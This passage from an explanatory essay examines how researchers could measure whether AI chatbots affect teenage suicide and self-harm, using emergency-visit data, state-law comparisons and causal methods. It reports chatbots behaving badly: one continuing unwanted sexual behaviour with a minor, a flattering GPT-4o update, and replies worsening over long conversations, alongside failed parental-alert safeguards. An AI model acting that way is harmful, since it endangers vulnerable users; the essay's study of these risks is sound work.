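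After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, which would raise a rate of 1% of posts to about 1.1%. The 95% interval runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise, so the evidence for any increase is modest. The increase was larger when a company removed or severely restricted something that sustained the relationship, such as the model itself or romantic conversation.

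These results describe forums rather than individuals. After a popular companion disappears, contented users may stop posting while upset ones arrive to protest, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody felt worse. Users often describe losing a companion as a death, and software that relies on word patterns could misclassify some of that mourning as suicidal thoughts. Do and colleagues generally included a change only if users had reacted badly to it or it cut off access completely, so the average response would tend to look stronger than the response to a typical change.

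Even a real rise in suicidal thoughts after people lose access to a chatbot could mean either that the chatbot had been protecting them or that losing it hurt them, although they would have been better off never starting. Similarly, people who quit smoking often feel worse for weeks, even though smoking was bad for them. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned before the Character.AI change that the withdrawal itself might put some young people at risk of self-harm.

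Researchers could partly separate these explanations by following people for longer. The shock of a loss should fade, while the loss of protection should last unless people replace it. Do and colleagues found that stress began to ease after the initial rise, but two weeks is too short to tell the explanations apart. A better comparison would include teenagers who reached the usual joining age after the ban, because they would go without the companion but have no relationship to lose.

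*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) also calls the August withdrawal a natural experiment, but it covers only the first 48 hours of social media posts. It found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. These figures show how some users talked about the model but don't measure self-harm. No published study appears to have tested whether hospital visits or deaths changed after any of these events.

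### American emergency visits from 2021 to 2025

Checking whether self-harm has risen as chatbots have spread is easier than studying individual events, but less reliable. The best recent figures come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singichetti and colleagues counted visits for suspected suicide attempts at 3,184 emergency departments, excluding self-harm without suicidal intent. These are the monthly averages for people aged 12 to 17.

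| Year | Suspected suicide attempts | All emergency visits | Attempts per 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,800 | 381,394 | 99.6 |
| 2022 | 3,540 | 427,278 | 82.9 |
| 2023 | 3,391 | 433,541 | 78.2 |
| 2024 | 3,225 | 440,170 | 73.3 |
| 2025 | 3,295 | 417,568 | 78.9 |

Neither the fall up to 2024 nor the rise in 2025 shows whether chatbots protect teenagers or harm them.

Nearly two-thirds of the fall had happened by the end of 2022, and ChatGPT came out only on 30 November that year. The pandemic is a more likely explanation than ChatGPT, because it had left many teenagers, especially girls, cut off from other people in 2021. The fall also looks steeper than it was, because teenagers made fewer emergency visits of every kind in 2021. Suspected attempts fell by 15% from 2021 to 2024, while suspected attempts per 10,000 visits fell by 26%.

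The same problem exaggerates the rise from 2024 to 2025. Suspected attempts increased by only 2%, while total emergency visits by this age group fell by 5%. If total visits had stayed the same, the 2025 figure would have been 74.9 instead of 78.9, so less than a third of the apparent rise came from additional attempts. The increase in attempts did end three years of decline, but many things besides chatbots changed in 2025.

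Trends in other age groups make a simple explanation based on chatbots even less convincing. The rate among people aged 18 to 25 was almost the same in 2025 as in 2021, while the rate among people aged 65 and over rose by 12%. If chatbots explained these trends, they would have protected teenagers, made no difference to young adults and harmed older people.

Changes in medical practice can also create a trend. *What Can Trends in Emergency Department Visits Tell Us* (Choi, Corredor-Waldron and colleagues, including Felton, 2025) examined visits by Americans aged 10 to 19 from 2006 to 2021. Visits with a diagnosis of suicidal ideation rose 459%, but visits for self-harm rose only 71% and suicides 66%. Part of the reason is that new rules in October 2016 told hospitals to record suicidal ideation as a separate diagnosis even when the patient had another mental illness. Doctors also had to start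 stating whether an injury was self-inflicted, and recorded self-harm rose as injuries of undetermined cause declined.

The CDC series began after those changes, but new changes could affect it in the same way. If hospitals respond to the news about chatbots by questioning teenagers more closely about their injuries, recorded attempts will rise. Most hospitals send in their records within 24 hours, which gives the series a great advantage over death records for studying a particular event.

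### How large an effect would have to be

When Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, the whole country was exposed to the release. A change to a chatbot affects only the people who use it, which dilutes any effect on the national figures. If a share *q* of a group is suddenly exposed, and exposure multiplies their risk by RR, then

new rate ÷ old rate = (1 − *q*) + *q* × RR = 1 + *q*(RR − 1)

The group's rate therefore changes by *q*(RR − 1). If a fifth of teenagers are exposed and their risk doubles, the rate for all teenagers rises by 20%.

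Felton's estimate for girls' emergency visits had a margin of about 665 visits either way, or 7% of the forecast. With data that noisy, a change of less than 7% would not stand out. About 19% of young Americans might use chatbots for mental health advice, judging by the surveys, so if they all started at once, the relative risk would have to exceed

1 + 0.073 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 1.4

For a single companion app used by 2% of the group, the relative risk would have to exceed 4.6. An effect exactly at one of these thresholds would reach significance only half the time, so the last column gives the relative risk needed for the customary 80% chance of detection.

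| Share suddenly exposed | Relative risk that matches the 7% margin | Relative risk for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| 19% | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 2% | 4.6 | 6.2 |

Suppose using a chatbot raised the risk by 13%, the average rise in suicides after a celebrity's suicide. With 19% of teenagers exposed, total visits among teenagers would rise by only 2.5%, which this method would almost certainly miss.

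The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that users had the same risk as everyone else before they were exposed, since distressed people are more likely to confide in a chatbot. The relative risk needed to exceed the margin depends on the share of expected self-harm visits that come from users. If the 2% who use a companion app would account for 10% of all such visits even if the app had no effect, a relative risk above about 1.7 would be enough.

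Substitution works in the other direction. If 10% of teenagers used a companion app before a ban but only two in five of them stopped using companions, the ban ended companion use for only 4% of all teenagers. Those who switched to another chatbot would also make the results harder to interpret if it was safer or more dangerous than the one they left.

#### Gradual adoption

Most people did not start using chatbots at the same time. If the share of teenagers who confide in one grew evenly from zero to 19% over three years, and doing so raised their risk by 40%, visits by teenagers would end up 7.6% higher but rise by only about 0.2% a month. Analysts of *13 Reasons Why* could not estimate the earlier trend in youth suicides to within half a percentage point a month, so an increase this slow would be indistinguishable from the trend. Felton's method would remove it, because he subtracted any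 steady rise before making his forecast.

An interrupted time series can detect the effect of a sudden change to a chatbot, but not the effect of chatbots' gradual adoption. A very large harm could build up over several years without any month looking unusual.

#### Harm and benefit that cancel

As in the invented example at the start, harm to some users can offset protection for others. If a chatbot doubles the risk for 5% of teenagers and cuts it by 36% for another 14%, the change in the overall rate is

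0.05 × (2 − 1) + 0.14 × (0.64 − 1) ≈ 0

Accounts in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) suggest that restrictions on companion apps could likewise harm some users and protect others. One user wrote that the app had helped them manage their mental health until the company shut out minors. Another described a chatbot that continued unwanted sexual behaviour after learning that the user was underage.

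Separate results by age and sex would help only if the harm and the benefit fall on different groups.

### Comparing states with different laws

Researchers can also use difference-in-differences, the method that *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* applied to Reddit users, to compare states, which reduces the reliance on forecasting. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American state legislatures and warns of a patchwork of rules that would complicate compliance. That patchwork would be useful to researchers because they could compare states with different rules.

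Suppose one state requires new safeguards for minors from 1 January. These invented figures are suspected suicide attempts per 10,000 emergency visits by teenagers.

| | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the new law | 80 | 77 | −3 |
| States with no such law | 75 | 74 | −1 |

The estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2. As before, this assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can check whether the rates changed by similar amounts in the several years before it.

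When states' laws take effect on different dates, researchers can test their impact repeatedly. A new television series or a bad winter might coincide with one state's law, but coincidence is much less likely to explain a drop in visits in ten states, each just after that state's law took effect.

Staggered start dates can also mislead researchers, a problem the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon analysed in 2021. Suppose that a law lowers the rate by two in its first six months and by another two in the next six. State A's law begins in January and State B's in July. From July, State B's rate falls by two because its law has just started, while State A's falls by two because its law's effect is still growing. Anyone who used State A as the comparison would conclude that State B's law had no effect. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing State B only with states that have no law yet, though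 few may be left if the laws spread quickly.

#### Choosing placebo groups

A law that protects only minors should not affect adults, so adults in the same state make a natural placebo group. People aged 18 to 25 face many of the same pressures as teenagers, so if their visits fell as much as teenagers' visits, something other than the law probably caused both declines. But companies might extend the new safeguards to this group, and then a real effect of the law would look like the effect of something else. People over 65 are less likely to be affected, but their visits have followed a quite different trend, so they are a weak comparison group for young people.

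Researchers can also check for changes that a chatbot law should not cause, such as a change in teenagers' visits for asthma or sports injuries when the law begins, or in their suspected suicide attempts on the same date a year earlier.

#### Where the comparison may break down

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Two other changes complicate a comparison of the states during the eight-week gap. Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors everywhere in the middle of it, and New York's schools had begun an all-day ban on phones in September 2025. A legislature worried about teenagers' mental health is likely to adopt several measures at once, and comparing states can't separate the effects of laws that start close together.

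Companies may also prefer to run one version of a chatbot for the whole country. If they adopted California's rules everywhere on 1 January, teenagers in Texas would gain the same protection on the same day, and a comparison of the two states would show no effect however well the rules worked. Researchers would need to test the chatbots from accounts in states with and without such rules to confirm that the replies differed.

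Single states also have far fewer visits. A state with a tenth of the CDC's total would record about 330 suspected attempts by teenagers a month, and chance alone could move that by 11% either way. Over a year the margin shrinks to about 3%, but other things have more time to change. The emergency sample that Felton used identifies only four broad regions, as Choi and colleagues note, so it can't be used to compare states. The CDC receives its records from state and local health departments, but its published analysis did not look at state trends.

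### Safeguards that fail in practice

The date a company announces a safeguard is a good guide to exposure only if the safeguard works. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk such as suicide. A researcher who knew only the launch date might expect self-harm among teenagers to fall soon afterwards.

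Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives reason to doubt that many parents received a warning. The organisation, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent account. Testers then wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations lasting from a few minutes to an hour, but no parent account received an alert.

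The organisation also ran longer tests over several weeks. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, an account that sent 990 prompts produced two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts, including 251 that psychiatrists had judged to call for a crisis resource. It also produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those topics.

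The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying than those last figures, which Tech Times UK put in the headline of *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Nobody would want a separate alert for each of 251 messages, but on the new accounts one timely alert would have been enough.

OpenAI told the newspaper that checking a parent's identity can delay linking accounts by several hours, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. Common Sense Media replied that some of its test accounts had been linked for more than three hours. It suspects that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is. The results fit that explanation, but the testers did not try the most important case, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months for homework and then mentions suicide for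 the first time.

#### Why a failed safeguard hides the answer

Common Sense Media reports that 40% of Americans aged 9 to 17 mention using ChatGPT. In *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, it adds that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. Suppose that parents have linked a tenth of those teenagers' accounts, and that an alert reaches them in a quarter of crises. The share of all teenage crises in which a parent receives an alert is then

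0.40 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 1%

Even if every alert prevented a hospital visit, visits would fall by only 1%, which is too little to detect. A study that found no change after the launch would show that the alerts had not greatly reduced visits nationwide. It would not show that a reliable alert is useless, let alone that chatbots have no effect on self-harm.

Age checks cause a similar problem. OpenAI says its software can identify teenagers who have registered as adults and move them to the protected version. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They talked about middle school and even gave their age as 13, but the software didn't move any of the accounts.

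After ChatGPT for Teens launched on 18 August 2026, replies also became more protective in some ways and less in others. Common Sense Media, which calls the launch a natural experiment, ran the same prompts before and after it. Among the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Nearly all replies contained a question before the launch, often to check whether the user was safe, but only 13% did afterwards. Given these mixed changes, a researcher could not predict whether self-harm should rise or fall. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, and the new school year began at about the same time.

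Hospital visits could rise because a safeguard worked. In a 2023 survey that Singichetti and colleagues cite, 9% of American high-school students said they had attempted suicide in the past year, and 2% said an attempt had left them with an injury that needed treatment from a doctor or nurse. If alerts led parents to seek emergency care for one in 20 of the other 7%, treated attempts would increase by more than a sixth even if total attempts did not. Researchers would therefore also need figures on deaths and serious injuries, which depend less on whether someone decides to seek help.

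OpenAI could make such studies more informative by publishing how many alerts it sends in each state each week. Researchers could then look for changes when alerts actually became common, and estimate their effect on the families they reached. If alerts reached parents in 4% of crises and visits fell by 1%, the fall among those families would be 25%. But the margin of error would also be 25 times as large, so a 7% margin for the whole group would become 175% for those families.

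## Where a conversation differs from a broadcast

A change to a chatbot, like the release of *13 Reasons Why*, gives researchers a date on which many people's exposure changed at once. Most conversations with chatbots don't coincide with such a change, and they differ from broadcasts in other ways that affect what researchers can infer.

| Feature | News story or drama | Chatbot | Effect on inference |
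|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The same for everyone | Different for each user | Checks by resemblance and matching method mostly lost |
| Start | A known date | A different date for each user | Timing weakened |
| Amount | Set largely by editors | Set largely by the user | Dose weakened |
| Version | Fixed once published | Often replaced within months | Results may not carry over |
| Response to the audience | None | Every reply depends on the user's message | Ordinary adjustment can mislead |
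| What it replaces | Usually other media | Perhaps a friend, a crisis line or silence | The effect depends on the alternative |
| Record | Rarely shows who saw what | Exact words and times | Gained |

### No shared story to imitate

After Robin Williams's death, millions of people heard the same facts, so researchers could check whether the extra suicides that followed were among people like him and by the reported method. Two people who talk to the same chatbot may have nothing in common but the software. Their conversations usually include no death to imitate and no shared information that could shift the national figures towards one method.

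Two of the four patterns that support the case against celebrity coverage, resemblance and matching method, mostly can't be used to judge chatbots. Their absence would not be evidence that chatbots are safe. If 100 people died by suicide because a chatbot convinced them that their lives were hopeless, their ages and methods might look just like those of everyone else who died by suicide that year.

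A dose pattern, in which more exposure goes with more suicides, is also weaker evidence of causation for chatbots than it was for newspapers. Editors decided how many days Marilyn Monroe's death stayed on the front page, but users decide how long they talk to a chatbot, and many probably talk longer when they feel worse.

There are exceptions. A user may ask about a celebrity's suicide, and news coverage of deaths after chatbot use could be contagious in the same way as coverage of other suicides. A faulty update can also expose millions of users to the same bad chatbot behaviour at once, as OpenAI's excessively flattering version of GPT-4o did in April 2025.

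### Chatbot use is not one exposure

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, had a language model play 30 kinds of vulnerable user in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 scored worst. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except among the Grok models. The same chatbot could be safe for one user and unsafe for another. Scores were highest when the simulated user was prone to psychosis or mania, and lower for depression.

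A study of "chatbot use" would average over all these differences. Suppose half of users use a chatbot that multiplies their risk of self-harm by 1.3, and the other half use one that multiplies it by 0.7. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the average relative risk is 1, and the study finds no effect. If four-fifths of users are using the safer chatbot a year later, the average falls to 0.82, even though neither chatbot has changed.

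### Risk that builds over a conversation

Most safety tests score single replies or short exchanges. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a group of mostly psychiatrists and other clinicians argues that such tests miss how people come to harm. Multi-turn tests often stop after five turns, while the conversations that worry clinicians can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. A person may also lose sleep, withdraw from friends and think about little besides these conversations, even if the chatbot never writes anything a test would mark as unsafe.

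There is some evidence that chatbots respond less well in longer conversations. The same article describes a 40-turn test by OpenAI, in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer. The October version was steadier. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulations, concerning behaviour also increased from turn to turn, but partly because the researchers had told the simulated user to try to draw out a harmful reply.

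Replies can also change over weeks. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that companion chatbots asked vulnerable users fewer probing questions over four weeks. The users' states showed no detectable change, and the drop was still about six percentage points when the mix of states was held constant. The drift therefore doesn't seem to be explained by a change in what users brought to the conversations.

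The clinicians propose treating the whole dialogue as the unit of study. Researchers would record when the first sign of risk appears, whether the chatbot's next replies reduce or increase it, and how long any safety message lasts. They would also ask the person how certain they feel, how strongly they want to keep talking and how they slept that night. This would make better use of a log than a single score would, but it would make the exposure harder to define. Researchers could look for deaths in the fortnight after a front-page story, but there is no obvious day to start counting from if risk builds over three months of conversation.

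### Feedback between the user and the chatbot

People who read about Marilyn Monroe's death in August 1962 could not change the newspaper coverage, but a person talking to a chatbot affects what it writes. The person's distress shapes their messages, and the chatbot's replies depend on those messages. Each reply may then change how distressed the person is, what they write next and whether they come back.

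Weilnhammer and colleagues experimentally tested parts of this loop. They found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, made the user message just before it calmer, and had the chatbot answer again. The new reply was much less concerning. They then kept the original user message and replaced the concerning reply with a safer one. The chatbot's next reply was also safer, and the difference remained detectable for five further exchanges.

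This is good evidence that each message affects the next replies. But the user was a language model, and the researchers scored the chatbot rather than the user's distress. They did not test how a reply affects a real person's state of mind, which matters most.

Because a chatbot responds to what the user says, a helpful reply can appear to cause harm. Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots and found that the odds of a chatbot bringing up outside help again after a change of subject were about ten times as high when the user had stated an intention to act as when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. In real logs, the people who received the most referrals would therefore tend to be those at greatest risk. An analysis that didn't account for this would find more self-harm after referrals, much as the Austrian newspaper study found more suicides after articles that printed a helpline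 number.

#### What a randomised trial can and cannot separate

Randomly assigning people to chatbots doesn't isolate the effect of what the chatbot said, because users also shape the conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a trial in which a therapist and an internet troll are both given a rude chatbot. The therapist soon calms the exchange, while the troll escalates it. The trial can measure the effect of being given the rude chatbot, but comparing rude conversations with civil ones would partly compare trolls with therapists.

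Their framework separates several questions that are easy to confuse. Applied to self-harm, four of them are:

| Question | What researchers would have to randomise |
|---|---|
| Is one chatbot safer than another? | Which chatbot each person gets |
| Does the way a chatbot opens matter? | The opening message |
| Does one reply matter at a certain point? | The reply, among conversations that have gone the same way so far |
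| Does a hopeless tone throughout raise risk? | Nothing they can assign directly, because the user helps to set the tone |

A company choosing between two versions needs only the answer to the first question. A court or a designer usually wants to know the effect of particular replies, which is harder to determine. Even when replies are randomised, it is hard to isolate the effect of one feature, since a warmer reply may also be longer or ask more questions.

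### Why adjusting for distress can hide an effect

Adjusting for distress can hide harm if earlier conversations helped to cause the distress. An invented example with three steps shows how.

1. On Monday, 1,000 teenagers talk to a chatbot and another 1,000 do not. The two groups are alike beforehand.
2. By Tuesday, the conversations have upset some of the users, so 40% of them are in distress, compared with 20% of the non-users.
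3. On Tuesday, 75% of the teenagers in distress talk to the chatbot, compared with 25% of the rest.

Over the next month, 10% of those who were in distress on Tuesday harm themselves, compared with 2% of the others. Tuesday's conversations make no difference, so all the harm the chatbot causes comes from Monday's. If everyone had used the chatbot on both days, 5.2% would have harmed themselves, rather than the 3.6% who would have if nobody had used it.

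| Analysis | Risk if used on both days | Risk if used on neither day | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 5.2% | 3.6% | 1.4 |
| No adjustment | 7.3% | 2.6% | 2.8 |
| Adjusted, teenagers in distress on Tuesday | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Adjusted, teenagers not in distress on Tuesday | 2% | 2% | 1.0 |

If researchers don't adjust for distress, the effect looks far too large, because distressed teenagers are more likely to return to the chatbot on Tuesday. Adjusting for distress makes the effect vanish, because Monday's conversations did their harm by causing distress, and comparing only equally distressed teenagers removes the difference the researchers are looking for.

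#### Marginal structural models

The weighting method suggested for diary studies is a way to fit a marginal structural model, which is an equation for the average outcome if everyone had followed a given pattern of exposure, such as using a chatbot on both days. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain how. Each person counts as

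weight = 1 ÷ probability of the exposure they actually had, given their history

In the example, 450 teenagers used the chatbot on both days, and 300 of them were in distress on Tuesday. Those in distress had a 75% chance of using it that day, so each counts as 1/0.75, or 1.33 people. The other 150 had a 25% chance, so each counts as four. The weighted group contains 400 people in distress and 600 not in distress, the same mix that Monday's conversations produced. This group's risk is 5.2%, and the same calculation for those who used the chatbot on neither day gives 3.6%. The weights remove the influence of distress on Tuesday's use but keep the influence of Monday's conversations on distress.

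The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. *Marginal structural models to estimate the causal effect of zidovudine* (2000) examined an early HIV drug that sicker men were more likely to receive. Men taking it died at 3.6 times the rate of men not taking it. Adjusting for their health at the start reduced the ratio to 2.3, and a marginal structural model that also accounted for later changes in their health reduced it to 0.7 (confidence interval 0.6 to 1.0), so the drug probably saved lives. If people turn to a chatbot as they get worse, it could look harmful for the same reason.

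Standard adjustment can hide a benefit too. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) describes a hypothetical group of 15,000 people in which constant exposure cuts the risk of a bad outcome from 66% to 48%. The raw comparison makes the exposure look harmful, with a risk of 51% among the exposed and 39% among the unexposed. Standard adjustment gives a risk of 59% for both groups.

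#### What the method assumes

As with diaries, weighting works only if researchers have measured everything important that affects both chatbot use and later risk. Robins and colleagues say that researchers cannot use data to test whether this condition holds.

Among people with the same history, there must also be some who used a chatbot and some who didn't. If 99 out of 100 teenagers in severe distress use a chatbot, the one who doesn't will count as 100 people, and the result may depend on what happens to that teenager. If all 100 do, there is nobody to compare them with.

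A third assumption, which statisticians call consistency, is that the exposure is well defined. This assumption is the hardest to defend for chatbots, because "talked to a chatbot on Tuesday" covers both careful and reckless replies. Researchers could define exposure by the kind of reply instead, but they would then also need to measure the user's messages that prompted it. A user and a chatbot can also exchange messages 20 times in an evening, and a diary study that asks a few questions a day would miss most of those exchanges.

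### What the person would have done instead

Whether a chatbot raises or lowers the risk of a person who confides in it depends on what they would have done otherwise. Someone who skips a television drama usually watches something else, but someone who doesn't confide in a chatbot might call a friend or a crisis line, visit a forum that encourages self-harm, or tell nobody.

In this invented example, 4% of people who confide in a chatbot harm themselves over the following months. The table shows where two groups of 1,000 users would have turned without the chatbot, and the risk of self-harm with each alternative.

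| Without the chatbot | Risk of self-harm | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to a friend | 2% | 200 | 500 |
| Call a crisis line | 2% | 100 | 100 |
| Tell nobody | 5% | 600 | 300 |
| Visit a harmful forum | 8% | 100 | 100 |
| **Cases without the chatbot** | | **44** | **35** |
| **Cases with the chatbot** | | **40** | **40** |

The same chatbot prevents four cases in group A and adds five in group B, so applying the results of a trial in one group to the other could be misleading. A trial could also mislead if it compared the chatbot with word games when people would otherwise have talked to a friend.

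In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey of 202 higher-risk American adults, the most common reason for turning to a chatbot was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%). Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, and 71% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so many users had somebody else to turn to, at least in principle. But 21% feared what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent, who was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, worried that nobody would look after him if they were admitted to hospital.

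Sixteen percent of the sample used AI as their only support, and 70% of that group had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. These users might be the ones most harmed by losing access to a chatbot, or the chatbot might have gradually replaced the people they used to turn to. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities. Asking users where they would have turned without a chatbot would help, though their guesses may be inaccurate.

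Chatbot use may also change who else a person can turn to. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them. They suggest that someone who always takes their troubles to a chatbot has fewer chances to learn that others would help. If so, a chatbot could be better than telling no one on any given night and still leave the person with fewer friends to call a year later. A trial lasting a few weeks would record the comfort but miss the later loss of friends.

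### What a chatbot makes possible

A chatbot can detect that a user is in danger and ask about it, which gives it a chance to help that no broadcaster has. Researchers can also compare different chatbot responses at the moment of greatest risk, when the choice of response is most likely to matter.

The other major advantage is the conversation log, which records what a person read and when. National studies of newspapers and television could not establish this. If researchers linked the log to health records, they could also see what happened to the person afterward.

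Researchers can rerun the chatbot's half of a conversation if the company has kept the old version and its settings. They could send the same messages 1,000 times to see whether a dangerous reply was rare or typical, then add a safeguard and see how often it changed the reply. But they can't rerun the person's half, so they still couldn't tell whether the person would have lived if the chatbot had replied differently.

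However, a chat log is a poor guide to a user's state of mind. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that people in very different states can write similar words, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

### Better comparisons than a broadcast

#### A person who encourages suicide

Michelle Carter's messages to her boyfriend were private, personal and responsive, so her case resembles the worst chatbot logs more closely than any newspaper story does. The judge based her conviction on a phone call in which her boyfriend had second thoughts and she told him to go on, rather than on the weeks of earlier messages. The call was not recorded, and the main evidence of what she said was her own later message to a friend, whereas a chatbot log would have preserved the exact words.

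This comparison requires a psychological autopsy of each death, with the full chat log as part of the evidence. To learn how common such exchanges are, and how often a chatbot talks someone out of an attempt, researchers would also need logs from similar users who survived.

#### The suicide of someone known

A 2020 meta-analysis, *Association of suicidal behavior with exposure to suicide and suicide attempt*, pooled 34 studies with almost 14 million participants and found that people who had known someone who died by suicide had 3.23 times the odds of later dying by suicide themselves (95% confidence interval 2.32 to 4.51). This increase is far larger than the 13% rise after a celebrity's suicide, which might suggest that closeness makes exposure much more dangerous, and many users feel close to their chatbots.

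But the figure is not adjusted for other differences between people, and the researchers say it cannot establish cause. Relatives share genes and often a home. The odds of later suicidal behaviour were also higher after the suicide of a friend or acquaintance (odds ratio 2.42, compared with 3.07 for a relative), so shared genes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But friends tend to resemble each other and often face the same troubles.

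The comparison fits chatbots badly in any case, because a chatbot does not die and so leaves its users with no bereavement and no example to follow. The figure of 3.23 therefore should not be applied to them, but the idea of measuring closeness is still useful. Researchers could follow new users of companion apps, record how attached they become, and check whether the same kind of reply has a larger effect on those who are more attached. They would need to measure loneliness and distress first, since both could lead to attachment.

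#### A drug under safety monitoring

A medicine may help most patients and harm a few, and the patients who take it are usually already ill. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* describes the same feedback problem with antidepressants. Taking them early in pregnancy affects later depression, which affects whether a woman keeps taking them, so adjusting for the severity of depression in the ordinary way gives a biased answer.

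Regulators can also pool trials to detect a rise in suicidal behaviour that individual trials are too small to reveal. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration did this with 24 antidepressant trials involving more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those given an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those given a placebo, and no participant died by suicide. The agency required a prominent warning. Some researchers later argued that the warning did harm by discouraging treatment. Alarming messages about chatbots carry a similar risk.

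This is the best of the three comparisons for judging whether a product is safe across a population. Following it would mean running trials before a major change and recording suicidal thoughts and self-harm the same way each time, so that researchers can pool the results. After release, it would mean collecting reports of suspected harm, comparing the reports with the number of users, and doing follow-up studies of any warning sign.

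A chatbot is harder to monitor than a drug. A tablet has the same ingredients for every patient and does not change in response to what the patient says. Doctors and pharmacists also record who received which drug, at what dose and on what date. An equivalent record for chatbots would need to include the version and safety settings used in each conversation, because evidence that one version is safe may not apply to the next.
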